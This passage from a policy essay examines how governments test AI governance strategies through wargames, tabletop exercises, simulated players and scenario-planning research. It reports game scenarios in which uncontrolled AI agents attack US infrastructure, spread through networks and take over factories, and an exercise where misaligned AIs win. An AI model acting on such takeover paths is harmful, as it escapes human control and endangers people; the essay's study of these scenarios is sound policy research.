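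Wider recruitment helps somewhat. CEPS invited people from LinkedIn and KPMG alongside researchers and campaigners, and Lempert and colleagues want future workshops to include civil society and ordinary citizens. But participants who all work towards the same goal will still tend to look for ways to reach it, however varied they are. The planners could instead give opponents the finished route and ask how they would block it. A developer's lawyer might quickly point out that a company could avoid the tests by calling its new model an update.

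## Games and exercises: futures in which other actors respond

In a game, one person would play that lawyer and another would play the regulator who has to answer. The methods described so far mostly test a strategy against futures that stay the same whatever the government does. But companies, rival states and voters will react to the strategy, and their reactions can make it fail.

Suppose a government introduces licensing early and, using invented figures, a licence costs a developer 20 units a year. The developer expects to need one for five years, and moving abroad would cost 150 units. It stays, because five years of licences cost only 100. Then a neighbouring state offers 60 units to any AI company that moves there. This cuts the cost of moving to 90, so the developer leaves and the government loses its power to inspect it.

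If the licence also covers foreign models sold in the country, as in the test against the UK futures, the developer can no longer avoid it by moving abroad. But the developer might withhold its newest model, and voters whose employers rely on it might demand an exemption. A believable threat to leave could be enough to win the exemption.

A stress test has to make developers' departure depend on the strategy being tested. If it just adds a future called "developers leave", developers leave even under voluntary commitments, when nothing is driving them out. Analysts using robust decision making can model the departure with a rule, for example that developers leave when licences cost more than moving. But they can write rules only for reactions they have thought of, and games are a way to find others.

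### How a game runs

In a tabletop exercise, people take roles and talk through how they would respond to an unfolding situation. In a strategic game, players represent parties with different interests, and each party's decisions change the situation the others face. Organisers use the terms loosely. RAND, for example, has called the same sessions both exercises and games.

A game about early licensing might go like this:

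1. *Roles.* Small teams play the government, two developers, a rival state and the opposition party. Each team receives a page on what it wants and what it can do, and keeps parts of it secret.
2. *Starting situation.* The organisers announce that licences become compulsory in six months. They can take the rest of the background from a published scenario set.
3. *Moves.* The teams negotiate for half an hour, then write down what they will do over the next six months.
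4. *Adjudication.* Referees decide what happens as a result, using their own judgement, fixed rules or dice. If a developer tries to move abroad, they rule on how many of its engineers agree to go.
5. *Debrief.* After several rounds of moves and rulings, the players step out of their roles, explain their decisions and discuss what surprised them.

The number of rounds matters. With only one, the neighbouring state could offer its subsidy, but the government would have no chance to respond.

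### Competing teams: Intelligence Rising and AI 2027

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured game in 2019. Players control states, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. Its three lead facilitators have published an analysis of their experience with 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024.

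The facilitators report that races between the teams were destabilising. Teams reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Cybersecurity played a critical role, and unexpected crises could change the direction of AI development. Cooperative development and a global moratorium both rely on such agreements, so their supporters have reason to study how the agreements broke down. The evidence is mostly the facilitators' own judgement, though an independent party collected it using structured questions.

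The AI Futures Project used games to help write its scenario, *AI 2027*. A teaching walkthrough of the scenario puts the number of exercises at roughly 25 and says the project also received feedback from over 100 people. Other groups can ask to run the exercise themselves or have the project run it for them, according to the project's *About Us*. The roles include governments, leading AI companies, people working on AI safety, and the AI. Whoever plays the AI draws its goals from a set in which some are aligned with human interests, some misaligned and some a mixture.

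### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND instead gives a single team a scripted crisis. Ten to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each exercise lasts two hours, has two turns and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Girven, of the RAND team, reports 52 runs over a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. The web page of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* gives the total as "hundreds".

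*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

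In all four runs, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed AI agents acting on their own, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so players asked for a faster way to trace such attacks. They also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

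The players also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but did not know which ones they were or whether the government could do it. When they needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Adding an emergency power improved triggered regulation's invented scores, but a power to suspend AI systems is of little use if officials do not know where those systems are running or whom to call.

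*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) also proposes better ways to find out what is happening, including earlier warning of biological threats and more intelligence work. But the format makes such proposals likely, because RAND's notetakers listen for missing capabilities and plans, and the players do not have to fund what they request.

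The script also limits the exercise. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, players get the same news in the second turn whatever they decided in the first. Because nobody plays China, the exercise can show that US officials would want Chinese cooperation, but not whether they would get it.

### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought together about 30 people in Ottawa. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that groups discussed five starting scenarios for 2030, from stalled progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. The participants did not play a game with moves and rulings.

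Participants still considered how others would react. In the scenario where the United States alone controls a superintelligence, several named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap in power grew too wide. Some foresaw a struggle inside the United States, ending in nationalisation or a military coup. In a less extreme scenario, with AI close to human level, the recommendations included licences for developing and deploying AI. In the closing discussion, participants called for agreed measures of AI progress and for responses prepared in advance for when AI crosses certain thresholds, an approach close to triggered regulation. But nobody played a developer who had to decide whether to accept the licence or leave.

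The lack of opposing players is most obvious in the scenario where China alone controls the superintelligence. Participants named no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". A player assigned to defend China's interests might have disputed this, or explained how an American monopoly would look from Beijing.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort policies into "no regrets" actions, useful in most or all of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. They suggest that governments may have to start on both kinds immediately, since a sudden advance could leave no time later. But some of the bets conflict. One, for a future in which AI stalls, is to remove regulatory barriers to its adoption, while another, for a future in which it keeps advancing, is to set international limits on adoption where needed. A government that tried both could expect companies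 to press for the first and resist the second.

| Series | Runs | Players | Who reacts to the players' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 in the published analysis | Teams playing states and AI developers | The other teams and the facilitators |
| RAND's "Day After AGI" | 52 by one count, "hundreds" by another | 10 to 16 people, usually as one country's senior officials | Nobody outside the team, which faces a scripted crisis |
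| AI 2027 exercise | Roughly 25 behind the scenario | People playing governments, companies, other groups and the AI | The other players |
| Canadian workshop | One day | About 30 people in discussion groups | Nobody, since the groups made no moves |

Governments have reasons to keep the results of their own games secret, and little about any they held in 2026 seems to be public.

### What one bad game proves

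If early licensing collapses in a game, the players have found at least one series of decisions that leads to collapse. Planners can go through the record and ask whether a real company or state could have made each decision. If so, the failure is possible, and planners can try to prevent it, for instance by agreeing with neighbouring states not to subsidise developers that leave. A game can also expose decisions that nobody has prepared for, such as which machines to shut down first.

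A game can't show how likely a failure is. If developers leave in three games out of four, we can't conclude that real developers have a 75 per cent chance of leaving, because the players are not a random sample of executives and the organisers chose the starting situation. The share of runs of a computer model that end in failure has the same limitation.

The number of runs does affect how much a game is likely to find. Suppose one group in five would think of a certain reaction, such as the subsidy. The chance that at least one of n groups thinks of it is

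1 − 0.8ⁿ,

which is 20 per cent for one group, 59 per cent for four and 89 per cent for ten. It takes 14 groups to pass 95 per cent. This assumes that the groups think independently, and groups recruited from the same think tanks may not.

A series of games without a failure therefore provides little reassurance. Even if the players and the situation were a random sample, four successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about 50 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

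### Rules, referees and players

Sceptics suspect that a game's outcome mostly reflects its designers' assumptions. One person played two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise and saw opposite results. In the first, the organisers had made the US government competent and very worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, they gave those qualities to China, which had much less leverage, and the AIs won easily. The AI's goals are drawn at random, but the designers still decide how many of the possible goals are misaligned.

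Referees have similar influence. In the licensing game, early licensing will probably survive if they rule that one engineer in ten would move abroad, and fail if they rule that eight in ten would. The best remedy is to replay the game from that point with the opposite ruling. If licensing fails under both rulings, the choice between them did not matter. If it fails under only one, the result depends on an assumption that someone can investigate, perhaps by looking at how many engineers moved when companies relocated in the past. The replay takes time, but without it organisers cannot tell whether the ruling decided the result.

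Short exercises are easier to repeat. RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of another scenario. These are still small numbers, and RAND changed Robot Insurgency slightly between runs. Smith and colleagues will not judge which policies are best until they have enough runs of a single scenario to look for trends. The short format's two turns, however, leave little room for one actor to respond to another, which is the main reason to play a game.

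The players are also rarely the people who would decide in a real crisis. Of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, current or former US officials filled 17 and analysts the other 33. One run had a single official among 12 players, nine of them junior analysts. This matters less when the aim is to find gaps, because RAND's players included former deputy secretaries and a junior analyst can notice a missing legal power as well as a minister can. The games are weaker evidence of whether a minister would use an emergency power against a popular company, because no player risks losing an election. RAND also looked for people whose work involved AI or national security, so a real cabinet might understand the problem more slowly.

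Another defence of games is that they give players useful practice. *Rehearsing the Future*, a forum post, argues that tabletop exercises build a "muscle memory" that written strategies cannot provide. This benefit depends on the players still being in office when the crisis comes, and experiments are needed to test whether practice improves their decisions.

### Simulated players

Language models can play the roles in a game, so organisers can run the game thousands of times while varying the subsidy, the cost of moving or the referees' rulings. A reaction that only one group in 200 would think of has a 99 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs (using the formula above, with 0.995 in place of 0.8).

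That calculation again requires independent runs, but a thousand games between copies of one model may be more like a thousand games between the same few people. If the model never generates a subsidy offer, more runs will not reveal that option. Using several models helps, but developers train them on much of the same text. That text also contains more of executives' and ministers' public statements than their private discussions, so a simulated company may follow the real company's public statements more closely than its board would.

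Organisers can have people and models play the same game and compare the results. If both usually make the same moves, the models probably simulate routine behaviour well enough. But a handful of human games will almost never include the rare reactions that make simulation attractive, so the comparison is a poor test of whether models get those right. For now, a strange move by a simulated developer is best treated as a possibility to check with someone who has run an AI company.

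## What is known about whether these methods improve decisions

Governments pay for scenarios, models and games in the hope of making better decisions. That hope depends on four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The method changes what people believe | People who use it end up with different beliefs from similar people who do not |
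| It changes what they choose | The same comparison, but of their choices |
| Their choices turn out better | Better results over many comparable decisions |
| Institutions keep using it | Use that continues after the first project ends and its champions leave |

Officials might leave a workshop more worried about fast AI progress and still vote for the policy they favoured before it. An institution could also run workshops for decades without making better decisions.

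There are few experiments, and most address the first two claims. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, and all three used students.

### Do scenarios reduce overconfidence?

Many scenario planners believe their method reduces overconfidence. Psychologists can test for overconfidence by asking people for a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the true figure. Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow, so the true figure falls outside them more than 10 per cent of the time.

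In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students give ranges for figures related to a business issue of their choice, such as a company's profit margin. Their ranges were wider after they used scenarios. But the experiment had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges just because they thought about the question twice.

Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. Their psychology students made long-range forecasts of figures such as Chicago's murder rate, and those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who read none. Phadnis and colleagues think the results may conflict because only Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group, or because the MBA students in the other study knew more about their topics.

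Phadnis and colleagues tested experts on real decisions at one-day workshops, where US transport agencies asked executives, officials and other specialists to judge possible investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert worked through one scenario in the morning and heard about the others in the afternoon. At one port, the experts changed 70 per cent of their 285 judgements, but their average confidence hardly moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. Overall confidence also did not change at a state transport department's workshop. Across the three studies, confidence rose in one, fell in another and stayed the same in the third, which is weak support for the idea that scenarios reduce overconfidence.

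The word "plausible" may be part of the problem. Scenario planners often ask for the most extreme plausible outcomes, expecting this to stretch people's thinking further than asking what is probable. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 264 graduates recruited online. Participants studied diagrams of the forces behind COVID-19 deaths and UK house prices, then gave a high and a low figure for a date up to a year ahead. The researchers asked some for "probable" figures, some for "plausible" figures and some for "surprising" figures.

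The average gap between high and low house-price estimates was £66,000 to £85,000 for "probable", £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 to £213,000 for "surprising", depending on the diagram's complexity. The effect was weaker for estimates of COVID-19 deaths, but "surprising" again produced the widest range. The Government Office for Science used plausible outcomes to set the scales of its AI scenarios, and it could easily ask its experts for surprising values in an additional round.

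But anyone can include the truth by making a range wide enough, so a wider range is not necessarily better. In a 1997 experiment that did check accuracy, Byram had people make an optimistic or a pessimistic prediction before estimating when they would finish a task. Whether the first prediction was optimistic or pessimistic had no effect on their estimates or accuracy.

### Do they change choices?

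The freight workshops show that a single scenario can influence experts. Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned experts to scenarios, keeping a similar mix of organisations in each group. Each group voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in its scenario. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment their group considered useful, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 per cent of changes overall. For investments the group considered wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes were against, compared with 53 per cent overall.

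This is not clearly an improvement. The agency wanted advice that would suit the next 30 years whatever happened, but the advice depended partly on which scenario an expert happened to receive. The result supports the worry that people who read one vivid scenario will start planning for it.

Showing people several scenarios is the usual protection, but it may also make their forecasts more extreme. In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast product demand and a stock market index under a best-case or worst-case scenario. Those who also saw the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts for the original one. An official who reads Slow Burn next to Take-Off might similarly exaggerate how different the two futures are.

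The freight experts who were most certain beforehand changed about 36 per cent of their judgements after one scenario, roughly half the rate of the others. This may partly reflect how the researchers measured change, because someone who already supports an investment with complete certainty cannot become more favourable. But the result may also mean that scenarios are least likely to influence ministers who are sure about the pace of AI progress.

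In another workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts recommended how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. For each type, their options ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to only setting aside money. After the experts considered several scenarios, the share of recommendations for committing to specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and the share for the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

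The study again had no control group, and the experts could see from the questionnaire which options were more flexible, so some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The statistical test also treated the 351 recommendations as independent although only 27 people made them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Flexibility isn't always an advantage, since a flexible strategy can still be changed too late.

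In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) compared scenario planning with traditional planning tools in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains instead of losses. For example, a minister with this bias might support a rule described as stopping 80 of 100 attacks but oppose the same rule described as letting 20 through. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than the traditional tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students reported decision quality themselves.

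*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios directly with forecasts. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. The tool presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the extra attention that group paid to worst-case futures.

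This is good evidence that the way analysts present uncertainty can change a decision. Whether the change is for the better depends on whether decisions should be judged by robustness or by expected value. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the Center for Climate Systems Research's description of the project, explains that the designers could define the "right" strategy because the fishery was hypothetical. A cabinet has no predefined right answer. If the worst futures are very unlikely and their damage would be easy to reverse, paying more attention to them could make its decision worse.

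### RAND's surveys of water managers

RAND surveyed people who had a real decision to make. In four workshops, it presented its analysis of the Inland Empire water plan to the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community representatives. Lempert (2008), in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, reports that the first three workshops compared traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and scenario discovery. He summarises the participants' views of two of these approaches as follows:

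| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that planners can use | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

Traditional scenarios gave the agency much of the information it needed. Scenario discovery added more useful detail and started a discussion of adaptive strategies, but participants expected decision makers to find it hard to follow. A government using scenario discovery for AI policy should therefore budget for people who can explain the results as well as people who can run the model.

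After the fourth workshop, which covered adaptive strategies, 40 per cent of participants thought climate change was more likely to harm the agency than they had before, and 35 per cent considered the consequences more serious. But 75 per cent had more confidence in the planners' ability to manage the effects. Support for investing soon in water efficiency increased, and Lempert says the analysis helped the agency decide to make more of these investments.

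In this case, beliefs, support for a policy and an actual decision all changed in the same direction. But RAND developed the method, ran the workshops and wrote the questions, and the agency might have made the investments anyway. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) describes its record of the workshops as a basis for refining the approach, which is not the same as evaluating it independently.

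### Cost, skill and staying power

The freight workshops needed 10 to 15 experts for each of three or four scenarios, so a single session could require 30 to 60 people for a day. The organisers also produced a detailed brochure and a video for each scenario. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* calls it surprising that managers have so little evidence about a method that uses so many resources.

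Scenario planning also takes skill, and McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning* warns that companies that rarely use it tend to do it badly. According to McKinsey, experienced managers delegate it to subordinates, while beginners get lost in details and never ask whether they are testing the right uncertainties. McKinsey adds that biases such as overconfidence can affect the very exercise meant to correct them. These warnings come from a consultancy's own experience, and consultancies benefit when clients think they need help, but governments that write AI scenarios once every few years could easily have the same problems.

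Scenario planning has been used for decades. According to Phadnis and colleagues, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies, reported using it by 1981. The Environment Agency has run its Thames plan since 2012. Long use suggests that managers find a method worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that the method improves decisions, since organisations also keep habits that do not help them. *Scenario thinking*, a history of scenario planning, challenges its usefulness for strategic management.

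It is harder to find out how often an analysis changes a decision. Analysts tend to publish the cases where a client followed their advice, as the Inland Empire agency did. Calculating a rate would require a list of all the analyses, including those that clients ignored. Even Shell, the best-known corporate user, had trouble acting on its scenarios. When Arie de Geus's team reviewed the company's use of them in the early 1980s, it mainly blamed the decision-making that followed, not the scenarios.

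### Why results are hard to score

The obvious test of a planning method is whether its users do better. Phadnis and colleagues cite a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But companies that were already successful may just be more likely to pay for planners. Many other things also affect a company's results, so researchers cannot tell how much the planning contributed.

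Robust plans have an additional problem, because a good one may look wasteful. In the invented scores, adding an emergency power to triggered regulation gained 25 points in the future without warnings and cost 5 points in each of the others. If the chance of that future is 20 per cent, the power is worth having, because

0.2 × 25 − 0.8 × 5 = +1.

But there is an 80 per cent chance that the dangerous future never arrives. Auditors will then see only the cost, and a sound decision will look like a mistake, just as fire insurance can look like a waste of money when the house does not burn down.

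AI policymakers can't check their judgement over many separate cases, as insurers can over thousands of houses, because all governments face much the same AI progress. If 50 governments choose strategies this year, comparing them could show which rules companies obey, but it would show how the strategies perform in only one future.

*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes similar obstacles in national security. If generals give each battle in a set a 70 per cent chance of success, researchers can in principle check whether they win about 70 per cent of them. But important events are rare, officials seldom state how likely they think something is, and governments often keep the most important judgements secret.

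### What researchers could measure instead

Researchers could still measure several things within a year or two:

- *Accuracy.* Officials give 90 per cent ranges for questions with an early answer, such as how many firms will use AI next year. Researchers check whether the ranges of those who used scenarios contain the answer more often.
- *Flaws found.* Teams examine a draft law with deliberate weaknesses, such as a threshold that ignores downloadable models. Reviewers who do not know which teams used scenarios count the weaknesses each team finds.
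- *Changes to the plan.* A ministry files its plan before the analysis, and an outsider compares it with the version in force six months later.
- *Response time.* Once a signpost reaches its trigger, an auditor records how long the government takes to act.

The second test best matches the purpose of a stress test, but it would need many teams. If 30 per cent of teams find a particular flaw without scenarios and 50 per cent find it with them, a trial would need about 90 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. No government could provide 180 cabinet committees for a trial, so researchers will probably continue to rely mainly on students and online volunteers. The same trial could include a group that uses scenarios written by a language model. If that group found as many flaws as the group using human-written scenarios,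 governments could save much of the cost of writing scenarios.

Interviews can help explain a trial's results. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, combined behavioural experiments with structured interviews of decision makers to evaluate scenario discovery. *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration* recommends following scenario studies in climate and energy research with an evaluation of both the scenarios and the techniques used to create them.

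### Evaluation in AI governance

Many foresight exercises have been run on AI governance, but there has been little evaluation of their effects. The published evidence from Intelligence Rising covers what happened in the games, not what players decided afterwards. The organisers of the RAND, European and Canadian workshops published no comparison between participants and similar people who had not taken part. The UK's health department clearly uses the government's AI scenarios, but that does not show whether its plans are better as a result.

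For now, governments have to judge these methods mostly on evidence from other fields, which may not transfer well. The freight experts advised on roads and ports and, as Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge, were not accountable for their recommendations. A minister deciding on early licensing would face lobbying from AI companies and blame for a mistake, and either could outweigh anything learned in a workshop. Phadnis and colleagues also do not know how long a scenario's effect lasts. An effect that fades after a month would do little for triggered regulation, which depends on decisions made years later.

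A government could collect better evidence the next time it stress-tests a draft AI law. It could randomly divide the officials involved into two groups, give one group the scenarios a month before the other, and ask both to record their recommendations just before the second group receives them. The second group would serve as a control at almost no extra cost, and everyone would still get the scenarios.
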